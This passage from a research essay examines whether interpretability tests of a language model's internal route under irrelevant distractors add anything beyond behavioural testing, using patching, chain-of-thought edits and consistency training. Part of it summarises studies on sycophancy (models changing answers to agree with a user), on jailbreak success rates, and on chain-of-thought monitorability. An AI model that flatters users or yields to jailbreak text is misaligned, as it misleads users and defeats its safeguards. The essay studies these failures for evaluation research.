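| Fix the written reasoning and patch activations inside it | A change in how the model uses the same text | A change in what the model would have written |
| Alter or remove written steps and see whether the answer changes | A change in which steps the answer depends on | Where in the model this dependence arises, and steps that other parts of the text duplicate |
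| Treat the written steps as the units of the route and compare their kind and order | A skipped check, an extra step or a wrong bridge entity | Any computation that the model doesn't write down |

The last method doesn't require access to activations, so it works with commercial models that show their reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues used a version of it, sorting sentences into categories such as recalling a fact, computing and expressing uncertainty. After stating a final answer, Qwen3-32B ended its reasoning 57% of the time without the added Shakespeare text and 68% of the time with it.

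Comparing written reasoning can mislead because the answer may not depend on every written step. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls a step "decorative" if changing it has little effect on the answer. A model could write "Mira lives in Kenya" both with and without the irrelevant context but depend on that sentence in only one case. Comparing the texts would then suggest that the reasoning stayed the same, and only an intervention, such as changing the sentence, could show that it didn't.

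### Patching inside fixed reasoning

Fixing the text solves the alignment problem, because every written token has a counterpart in the other run. It also makes it possible to separate a distractor's effect on writing from its effect on answering. Let M(w, a) be some measurement, such as the probability of "Nairobi", when context w is in the prompt as the model writes and context a is there as it answers. With D for the distractor and F for neutral filler,

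M(D, D) − M(F, F) = [M(D, F) − M(F, F)] + [M(D, D) − M(D, F)]

The first bracket is the effect of having the distractor present when the model writes its reasoning, and the second is the effect of having it present when the model answers. If M(F, F) is 0.95, M(D, F) is 0.83 and M(D, D) is 0.80, the written reasoning accounts for 0.12 of the 0.15 drop. Measuring M(F, D) would show whether the two effects depend on each other. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses a similar two-stage design, in which the model writes its reasoning from one set of documents and answers from another.

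A researcher can study how the model uses the fixed text by patching activations at tokens within it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, did this with three models of about 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They used pairs of questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. The models' reasoning differed in length and format between the two questions, so the researchers padded the texts to equal length and gave both the same closing phrases. They then patched the residual stream at the answer token in the reasoning.

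In the main example, recovery reached about 0.5, which means the two answers are tied if the two runs favour their answers equally strongly. In the middle layers, the effect of patching the reasoning token faded as patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. This suggests that those layers carry the written result to the answer. Other question pairs gave a similar pattern.

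The patched token was the written answer itself, so the experiment shows that these models partly copy their conclusion from the text, but not that they depend on the steps leading to it. The models tested may also rely unusually heavily on written reasoning, which raised their accuracy on a set of maths problems by about 10%, compared with about 5% for the full R1 model.

For the Mira question, patching "Kenya" in the written reasoning and measuring the effect just before the model writes the capital would be more informative than patching "Nairobi". If the important reasoning tokens are unknown, many can be patched at once, but this needs a control because any large patch can do damage. *Bypassing the Rationale* compares the harm from patching reasoning tokens with the harm from matched patches elsewhere.

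### Altering the steps

A tester without access to activations can edit the model's written reasoning instead, and these edits can have large effects on its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models to make them omit something that appeared in over 99% of their normal answers. With the hints, it appeared in under 15% of the Qwen models' answers and in about 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's, depending on the hint.

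Models often recover from irrelevant insertions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine models on 600 maths problems that all nine could solve. They interrupted each model's own reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, adding a wrong step, or paraphrasing everything written so far. Each model then continued from each altered text eight times.

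In most settings, nearly every problem still had at least five correct continuations out of eight, but the models often wrote more before reaching the answer. The Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 54% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 167% for QwQ-32B and 665% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, not counting the inserted text. The models usually responded to the interruption with something like "Wait, hold on" before returning to the problem.

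Paraphrasing was the most harmful change, although it kept the meaning. It also shortened the reasoning in seven of the nine models. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and that the models then produced fewer of them. Doubt appeared in 15.3% of sentences in unaltered reasoning and 7.6% after a paraphrase. Rewriting two texts to make them easier to align could therefore change the behaviour being tested.

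Some of the extra length may come from the restart rather than the inserted text. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote at least 330% more after every kind of change, including a correct step written by another model. The study has no baseline in which the model restarts from the unaltered text. It also covers only problems that every model had solved, which biases the results towards stability, and it puts the irrelevant text in the reasoning rather than in the prompt.

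A distractor in the prompt may be harder to trace because its influence can be spread across the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied hints that affected a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Their influence was subtle, built up over the text, and persisted after the researchers removed the hint. Deleting one sentence at a time might miss such an influence because no single step carries it. Deletion can also fail because the model writes the same idea again later, so the researchers kept resampling until similar content no longer returned. Some planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects.

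### Comparing written reasoning with direct answers

Some studies compare a model's activations when it writes out its reasoning with its activations when it answers directly. This comparison offers a way to avoid aligning token positions between runs, though it doesn't test distractors. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took the outputs of attention heads at every token of the written reasoning and patched them into a single position in the direct-answer run, just after "The answer is". Because every patch went to that position, the two runs didn't need matching positions.

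They used Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short maths problems. Patching single heads had little effect, so they grouped the written tokens by part of speech, chose the three most influential heads for each group and patched all the chosen heads together. This reduced the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the run with written reasoning by roughly 38%, from 0.3865 to 0.2415 (the maximum possible is about 0.69).

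Two controls help explain this. Patching in activations from a different problem's reasoning also moved the output in the right direction, but less. So part of what the patch carried must have been useful across problems, such as a general signal about the kind of answer expected, and part was specific to the problem. Random activations did not reproduce the improvement, even though the researchers chose heads for that control by the same kind of ranking. A distractor test could also use the cross-problem control. If patching from another problem's distractor-free reasoning helps as much as patching from the same problem's, the distractor has probably disturbed something more general than the representation of Kenya.

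When Dura and colleagues switched off the chosen heads, the number of problems the model solved with written reasoning fell from 21 of 32 to none. Switching off randomly chosen heads left 12 correct, but switching off heads selected with random activations left only 4, so the real selection's effect was just four problems larger than that control's. Switching off the chosen heads also cut accuracy on bare sums such as "14 + 312 =" from 34% to 9%. These heads seem to support arithmetic and answer formatting in general, so they wouldn't be a precise marker for a reasoning route.

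In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Plaat and van Stein made a similar comparison using individual features. They tested Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on GSM8K maths problems, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. Copying features from the run with examples into the run without them raised the probability of the correct answer in the larger model, but did not reliably help the smaller one.

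In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the runs, so a tester who kept only the features with the biggest differences would have missed much of the useful signal. However, the study provides little evidence about written reasoning, because it patched only the last token of the prompt at layer 2, before the model began writing. Also, only one of the two prompts had examples, so the features may reflect the presence of any examples rather than step-by-step ones. Dura and colleagues avoided this problem by putting an example with a direct answer in the comparison prompt.

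### An influence that patching could not localise

All the patching methods assume that an influence passes through a limited set of places. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for such a set but did not find one. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 398 multiple-choice questions, with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believed a particular wrong answer. The sentence doesn't change the correct answer, so it counts as a distractor here, although a reader could reasonably give an expert's opinion some weight.

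The model gave the professor's answer to 112 questions, 48 of which it had answered correctly without the hint. For the patching tests, the researchers copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it and measured how much of the correct answer's lead returned. They compared these cases with control questions where the hint had not changed the answer.

The researchers ran seven tests, varying the layers, the positions and the way of choosing sites. Only one test, a search over six layers and the last 24 token positions in 33 changed cases and 33 controls, gave a positive result. They counted positions back from the end so that runs of different lengths would line up. The advantage over the controls disappeared when they patched the best sites simultaneously, and also when they tested chosen sites on held-out cases.

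Yet the hint's effect was easy to detect without examining the model's internals. In a small test, GPT-5.4 was given the question, reasoning, answer and answer key, and it correctly classified all 22 cases as changed or unchanged. A rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show that the written reasoning helped. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 73% of the cases the researchers labelled, but a mention doesn't show how the hint affected the model.

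The search may have failed to find a site for several reasons. The influence may be spread over many components, or over the written reasoning, which the model had finished before it reached the final positions. The right site may lie outside the layers and positions searched. The measure may also have hidden a real effect, because it divides the lead a patch adds by the lead the hint took away and caps the result at 1. Suppose a patch adds 3 points to the correct answer's lead in every case. A control that lost 2 points then scores 1, while a changed case that lost 10 scores 0.3. Li and colleagues therefore don't treat the negative results as evidence that no compact mechanism exists.

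This matters for any test that measures a route at a few chosen sites. If patching those sites has no effect with either filler or the distractor, the two results will match and the route will look stable, even though the test has not measured it. A tester should first show that the method can locate the relevant step without a distractor and can detect a known change. If it can't do both, the tester should report the route as "not measured". Broader methods, such as fixing the whole text or resampling it, may still show whether the distractor's influence passes through the written reasoning, but not which components carry it.

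### When the intervention changes the mechanism

Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers if the model responds to it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University manuscript submitted to the COLM 2026 conference, tested this in four experiments. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B added pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, it first wrote 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, and so on.

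In the first experiment, the researchers changed a digit in one step, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. Across five kinds of step in 256 problems, the number matched 39.3% of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time.

In the second experiment, the model continued freely after the change. In a sample of 60 continuations, it explicitly corrected the error in 73.3%, carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%, and reached the correct answer without mentioning the error in the rest. The model therefore detected most of the changes, so it may have stopped relying on a step because the step looked wrong.

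The third and fourth experiments tested this idea on one of the addition steps. The model usually followed the changed number when the researchers patched it in at layers 5 to 19, but mostly kept its original result when they patched it in at earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check the text, so an error introduced after the check can go undetected.

For the final experiment, they recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head draws on each token, on 20 other problems. They then forced those patterns on the model as it read an altered step:

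| Attention pattern | Result followed the altered step |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| From runs with an altered step | 14.7% |
| From unaltered runs | 73.3% |

Freezing attention in patterns taken from altered runs did not make the model follow the error, so freezing alone does not explain the effect. The model probably uses the written number normally but draws on other information when the number looks wrong. If so, an ordinary edit would make the written step seem much less important than it usually is. But forcing a normal attention pattern onto faulty text is also unnatural, so the 73.3% figure doesn't directly measure how much the model normally relies on the step either. The effect was also weaker at most other steps, and the task was easy enough that the model may have been able to add the numbers without writing anything.

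A single wrong digit seems to trigger the switch here, whereas the backup components that McGrath and colleagues found took over when they removed a layer.

A distractor could make the problem worse by changing how often the model notices an edit. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text reduced self-checking. Suppose a tester changes "Kenya" to "Japan" in the written reasoning, and the model follows the change more often when the prompt includes the distractor about Jonas. The model may depend more on the written step, or it may just be checking less. Counting explicit corrections in each condition would help distinguish these explanations, and so would repeating the edit with attention patterns from unaltered runs of the same condition. The tester could also resample the step from the model instead of editing it, because the model is less likely to treat its own plausible wording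 as an error.

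## Deciding whether route stability should count in an evaluation

The main argument for counting route stability in an evaluation is that it could help predict how a model handles prompts outside the test set, which can't include every irrelevant sentence a user might add. If a model looks up Mira's country whether the prompt also mentions Jonas, the weather or a football match, it will probably do the same when the prompt mentions something new. Sun's addition results fit this idea, since accuracy declined smoothly within families of problems that had similar circuits.

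According to Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, people commonly make the stronger assumption that a model will generalise on a task if and only if it has learned a correct algorithm for it. The "if" part is too strong, because a model with a sound route can still give a wrong answer when a competing signal outweighs it. The "only if" part is more plausible, but a task can have several correct algorithms.

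A change of route can be an improvement, so an evaluation that simply rewarded a higher stability score would penalise a model that started looking up Mira when a second country appeared. It would also favour a model that always named the first country mentioned.

### What an internal measure has to add

Anyone who can patch a model's activations can also run it on more prompts, usually in much less computing time. An internal measure is therefore worth adding only if it predicts failures that behavioural tests miss when given similar computing time.

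For example, patching in an unknown name could reveal that a model isn't looking up Mira, even if it has answered every question correctly. But a tester who suspects the first-country rule can put Jonas first and check the answer instead. The internal test is most useful when nobody suspects the rule, or when the prompts that would expose it are rare or hard to write.

### A pass/fail test for database queries

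*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes scoring models on their internal mechanisms as well as their answers. Its example task is turning an English request into a database query. The prompt can include a schema, which lists the names of the table and its columns. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema has a table called "backup" with a column called "website", so the correct query is "SELECT website FROM backup". The expected route is to read "backup" and "website" from the schema.

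They fine-tuned two copies of TinyStories-33M, a 33-million-parameter model previously trained only on short stories. The schema appeared in every training prompt for one copy and in none for the other, so the second copy had to learn which names usually go with which English words.

For the internal test, they wrote 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one schema word. For each pair, they measured how much the change lowered the model's preference for the correct name:

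Δ = logit difference with the correct schema word − logit difference with the replacement

An example passes if it meets three rules:

1. **Sensitivity.** The size of Δ is at least 0.4, so the model's preference depends on the schema word.
2. **Recovery.** The researchers patch the state at the schema word from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. At least one layer must restore 90% of Δ.
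3. **Reuse.** The layer that most often works across all the examples must also work for this one.

For example, if Δ is 2 and patching layer 1 restores 1.9 of it, recovery is 95%. The example passes if layer 1 is also the most common successful layer.

| | Trained with schema | Trained without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that pass all three rules | 76% | 59% |
| Correct table and column names, tested as trained | 99.1% | 93.5% |
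| Exactly correct queries, tested as trained | 94.0% | 72.1% |
| Exactly correct queries, schema in the test prompt | 94.0% | 10.4% |
| Exactly correct queries, no schema in the test prompt | 0.0% | 72.1% |

Habibi and colleagues argue that accuracy can't reliably reveal the difference between these models. They rely mainly on the second row, where the accuracy gap is about 6 points, compared with 17 for the rules. But their other accuracy results show larger gaps than the rules do. The gap in exactly correct queries is 84 points when the test prompt includes the schema, and 22 points even when each model gets the kind of prompt it was trained on.

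The 84-point gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The second model had never seen a schema in a prompt, so the unfamiliar format may have disrupted it. It still got 83.6% of the names right. A fairer behavioural test would rename a column in the schema and check whether the query uses the new name. This test is close to the first rule, which needs only the model's output scores.

The second and third rules may add little. The two prompts differ in only one word, so restoring that word's state in an early layer almost recreates the original prompt, whichever route the model uses afterwards. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the passing examples in the model trained with the schema. Reporting the number of failures at each rule would show whether the internal rules excluded any examples.

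A model trained without schemas also passes the test for schema checking 59% of the time, which is odd. We can't use the rules to tell a habit of checking the schema from a general sensitivity to words in the prompt. Most of the gap between the models came from replacements with a similar meaning. The pass rates were 55% against 25% for one kind of these replacements and 80% against 45% for another. With unrelated words, the models differed by 5 to 10 points. The overall gap of 17 points has a margin of error of roughly 13 points, if we treat the two sets of 100 results as independent.

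The gap stayed between 10 and 20 points when Habibi and colleagues tried other thresholds. They acknowledge that the thresholds need calibrating on models whose mechanisms are known. They also limit their proposal to tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm, which avoids penalising models for choosing one of several valid methods in open-ended work. The experiment did not add distractors, so it is evidence about testing for a route, not about testing whether the route stays the same.

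### Predicting which rewrites change an answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried to predict which rewrites of a question would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They used 500 MMLU questions and six published rewrites of each, including one with a red herring. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly. Of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions, 193 (8%) led to a wrong answer.

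Their predictor combines three numbers:

- **Margin:** how far the correct option's score is above the best wrong option's score on the original question.
- **Displacement:** how far the rewrite moves the final token's residual stream at layer 52.
- **Gain:** the displacement at layer 54 divided by the displacement at layer 52.

If the displacement grows from 10 at layer 52 to 14 at layer 54, the gain is 1.4. Failure was more likely when displacements and gains were larger, and less likely when margins were larger. These numbers describe how far a state moves, which is much easier to measure than a causal route.

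Hu and colleagues tested the predictor on questions and kinds of rewrite they had not used to fit it. Its AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone. For Gemma 4 31B, using layers 38 and 45, the AUCs were 0.910 and 0.787.

However, the margin can be computed from the original question alone, while the internal measurements also require running the model on the rewrite. A tester who has run the rewrite through 54 of Qwen's 64 layers can get the model's answer by running the remaining 10, so the predictor saves almost no work in an ordinary benchmark. It is more useful for studying where failures develop.

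Comparing rewrites of the same question gives better evidence that the internal numbers add information. For 92 questions, some rewrites caused errors and others didn't. The margin on the original question is the same for all its rewrites, so it can't be used to predict which ones cause errors. A combination of displacement and gain ranked the harmful rewrite higher in 81% of pairs, compared with 62% when using only the kind of rewrite.

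The advantage over the margin did not fully carry over to new data. On rewrites of questions from ReClor, a logical reasoning test, the original predictor had an AUC of 0.926 for Qwen, while the margin alone reached 0.956. A second version, which Hu and colleagues developed after seeing this result, used displacement at layer 54 instead of gain and reached 0.978. The two versions contain the same information, because displacement at layer 54 is essentially displacement at layer 52 multiplied by gain. Whether the internal measure beat the behavioural one therefore depended on how the researchers wrote the formula. Only 15 of the 604 rewrites caused errors, so all three figures are uncertain.

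The original predictor also predicted an average failure risk of 10.0% for these rewrites, but the actual failure rate was 2.5%. It could still rank rewrites by risk, but a developer could not have read its output as a probability of failure.

Some of the MMLU rewrites may not have been fair tests. When the researchers screened a sample with an AI system, it classified only 61 of 100 red-herring rewrites as preserving the original task. The predictor's AUC was still 0.953 on the rewrites that passed, but these included only 19 failures.

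The experiments also show that distance is an incomplete measure of stability. In 72 failures, Hu and colleagues moved the final token's state at layer 54 halfway back towards its state on the original question. This corrected 51.4% of the answers, while random changes of the same size corrected 2.8%. Two distractors can therefore move a state equally far and have very different effects.

Internal scores could still help testers choose prompts. On 241 new questions, the researchers used the predictor to search for risky rewrites without looking at the model's answers. About 20% of the rewrites it selected caused errors, compared with 2.5% of those it rated low-risk. A good comparison would be a search using each rewrite's margin, which is also a graded score but doesn't require access to activations.

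### Predicting errors without an answer key

Testers with an answer key don't need to predict failures on prompts they have already run. Once people are using a model, there is usually no key, and it would help to know which answers to distrust. Huang and colleagues tested failure prediction with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, adapts the interchange test. Suppose the model answers Nairobi when the prompt includes Jonas, and a tester wants to know whether to trust it. The tester takes the state that should represent Mira's country and writes it into several other prompts the model already answers correctly, such as "Aiko lives in Japan. The capital of the country where Aiko lives is". If the model now answers Nairobi to those prompts, it has probably represented Mira's country in its usual way. If it doesn't, the original answer may have come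 from somewhere else, so the method gives that answer a lower score.

The behavioural baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. The table shows AUCs for the best-performing version of each method in three of the ten changed conditions.

| Condition | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU with an added distractor | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Price comparisons in a different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 |
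| Instruction-following task with increased length | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten conditions. The distractor result is the most relevant here, but the advantage is small, and the standard deviations are 0.011 and 0.028. On MMLU without the distractor, confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU covers many subjects and the only mechanism they could identify for all of them was the multiple-choice format. The method needs a good idea of the expected route, which nobody has for an exam that mixes subjects.

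The method also needs about K times as many runs as the confidence score if the tester inserts the state into K other prompts. With K = 10, the tester could instead use those runs to ask the question in ten different ways and check how often the answers agree. Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and probes, so it is unclear whether it would beat this behavioural check.

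They also found that some states in early layers strongly affected the answer but did little to predict whether it was correct, probably because the model computes these states easily even when it later makes a mistake. In the Mira question, the step that represents Kenya could pass every interchange test while the distractor interfered with a later step. A report of a "stable route" should therefore name the steps the tester measured.

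Neither of these studies measured the stability of a whole circuit. Other researchers have directly tested scores for how much the route diverges, and these predicted less well. Han and colleagues' index had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.68 for changes in wording.

### How much repeated testing already reveals

A single accuracy score is a weak baseline for judging internal measures, because testers can also repeat and vary their prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four closely related prompts.

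The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated runs and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. The same models solved every family of related prompts when one success in four was enough, so most of these failures were on tasks the models could do.

Part of the fall comes from repetition alone. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would be right four times in a row about 89% of the time. The four-in-a-row rate is still useful to know before relying on a model for a repeated task. However, Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the questions are not a random sample of easy ones.

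Hu and colleagues also found that simply reordering the options in multiple-choice questions can expose unstable answers. They tested four orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one and none did so in all four. Testing with a single order would have missed most of these failures, but finding them required only the model's answers.

Repeated tests can't explain why an answer changed, and they are limited to the variations the tester thought of. But they work on any model that people can query, whereas route tests need access to activations and, as with Makou and colleagues' circuits, a lot of computing time. A company could run route tests on its own model and publish the results, but outsiders would find them hard to check.

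Companies with full access are also focusing less on complete explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. An evaluation that required a complete circuit for a leading model would therefore depend on a goal that two of the best-placed teams no longer prioritize.

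They still consider internal measurements important. Lindsey expects problems to become harder to catch by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. That makes narrow internal tests more valuable, especially for behaviour that testers can't easily provoke. Testers can check whether a model uses one particular fact without explaining everything else it does.

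Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, but presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, testers should find it easier to state and check expected routes in large models, though they would still have to show that a stable route predicts something useful.

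### Training a model to be stable

Besides measuring stability, a developer could train for it by rewarding a model for having similar activations with and without irrelevant text. This might make the model more reliable, but it would also change what a high stability score means.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to make models ignore additions to a prompt. One kind of addition was a user's opinion, such as "I like answer A", before a multiple-choice question. Models often change their answers to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. The other kind was jailbreak text, which is meant to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

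Output training fine-tunes the model to give the same response with the addition as it gave without it. Activation consistency training, which the researchers introduced, works on the residual stream instead. It minimises

loss = average over t and l of ‖h(with addition) − h₀(without addition)‖²

Here h is the residual stream at token t and layer l in the model being trained, and h₀ is the matching activation in the original model. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. Training on every position made the model's behaviour unstable.

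A patching experiment had suggested that matching the activations could work. Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 49% of the time when the prompt included the opinion. That rose to 86% when the researchers copied activations from the prompt without the opinion into every layer, but only to 65% when they copied them into a single layer. Activation training produced some of this effect without any patching, and the trained model avoided sycophancy 64% of the time.

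Output training and activation training reduced sycophancy by similar amounts across the models tested, but they had very different effects inside Gemma 3 4B. Output training made the model's behaviour more consistent but moved its activations with and without the opinion further apart. Activation training brought those activations closer together but hardly improved the measure that output training was designed to improve.

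A tester who used activation distance as a stability score would have concluded that output training made Gemma 3 4B less stable. Distance is a crude score, and a causal test might have found that the trained model ignored the opinion in both prompts. Even so, the model's behaviour clearly became more reliable while its activations became less similar across the two prompts.

Output training also worked better against jailbreaks. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. With both, they succeeded 6.6% of the time, so adding activation training had no clear benefit. However, the model answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful after activation training (88.3%) than after output training (75.5%).

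These results help explain why a stability score becomes weaker evidence once developers train for it. A model that wasn't trained on the score might score well because it consistently looks up Mira's country. That lookup would also help it with new prompts, so the score would be informative. Training on the score could raise it in other ways. For instance, the measured activations could become similar while Jonas still affects the answer at positions or in components that the score doesn't cover. Activation consistency training applies only to the prompt, so it doesn't directly constrain what happens while the model writes its response.

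A model could also become stable by ignoring too much. Irpan and colleagues warn that it might learn to disregard useful information along with irrelevant cues. If "Jonas once visited Peru" becomes "Mira has moved to Peru", the route and the answer should both change. They also point out that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe if its original behaviour was bad, so they selected training examples where it was safe.

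Developers can still train for stability if it helps, but they then need to judge the result with measures not used in training. For activation training, these could include new kinds of distractor, interchange tests at untrained positions, and prompts in which the added sentence changes the correct answer. If the trained score improves but results on these measures don't, the model has probably learned to raise the score without becoming more stable.

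### Three possible uses

The evidence needed depends on what someone plans to do with the result.

| Use | Decision it would inform | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Research diagnostic | Which explanation of a failure to test next | A neutral-filler control, a noise floor, and an intervention that supports the explanation in that model |
| Reported supplement to accuracy | How far to trust accuracy on untested prompts | Better predictions than behavioural tests of equal cost, on new questions, distractors and models |
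| Pass/fail requirement | Whether a developer may release or use a model | The evidence for a supplement, plus known error rates, agreement between methods, and results that hold up when developers train for the test |

Route stability is easiest to justify as a research diagnostic, because a mistaken result mainly wastes time. A researcher who finds that a distractor leaves the lookup of Kenya intact but adds support for Lima can test a repair aimed at that support. The finding doesn't have to apply to other models, and the researcher can look at several methods without combining them into one score. If an unstable circuit passed a transfer test, the researcher would look for a different explanation.

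A route stability score reported as a supplement has to help someone who already has good behavioural results. One way to check this is to start with questions that the model answers correctly across repeated runs, reordered sentences and several distractors. Suppose 900 questions pass, and an internal test flags 100 of them as unstable. The tester then tries new kinds of distractor and finds errors on 12% of the flagged questions and 3% of the others. That is 12 errors among the flagged questions and 24 among the rest, so the flagged questions are a ninth of the total but account for a third of the errors.

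In this invented example, the internal test adds information. It would be worth reporting regularly only if using the same amount of compute for more behavioural tests found fewer of those 36 failures. The comparison should also include models not used to design the test, since the ReClor results show that an advantage can easily disappear on new data.

A report on route stability should name the model, task, distractors, method and steps measured, and give the noise floor beside the score. It should also describe how the route changed, because readers can't tell from the score alone whether the change was harmful.

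Habibi and colleagues want future benchmarks to require certification of a model's mechanism alongside accuracy, especially in high-stakes fields. Their results show that a cut-off would be hard to set. A cut-off of 70% would pass the model trained with the schema and fail the other one, but we can choose that number only because we already know which model is which. To set a cut-off that applies to other models, researchers would need to test many models with known mechanisms, including models that reach the right answer by different valid routes.

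Even a fairly accurate test could fail many good models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models rely on a harmful shortcut, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly fails 10% of the others. It would correctly fail 45 models and wrongly fail 95. Requiring models to pass the test would also give developers a strong reason to train for the score, which would make the original error rates out of date.

For many high-stakes tasks, a behavioural requirement would be simpler and fairer than an internal one. If a system has to use the supplied schema, testers can rename its columns and require the queries to use the new names. If it has to use a patient's current record, they can change a relevant entry and check that the answer changes, then change an irrelevant one and check that it doesn't. Developers could meet these requirements with any sound route. An internal requirement would make more sense where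 testers can't safely or practically create the situation that matters, but they would then have the least behavioural evidence for checking that the internal test works.
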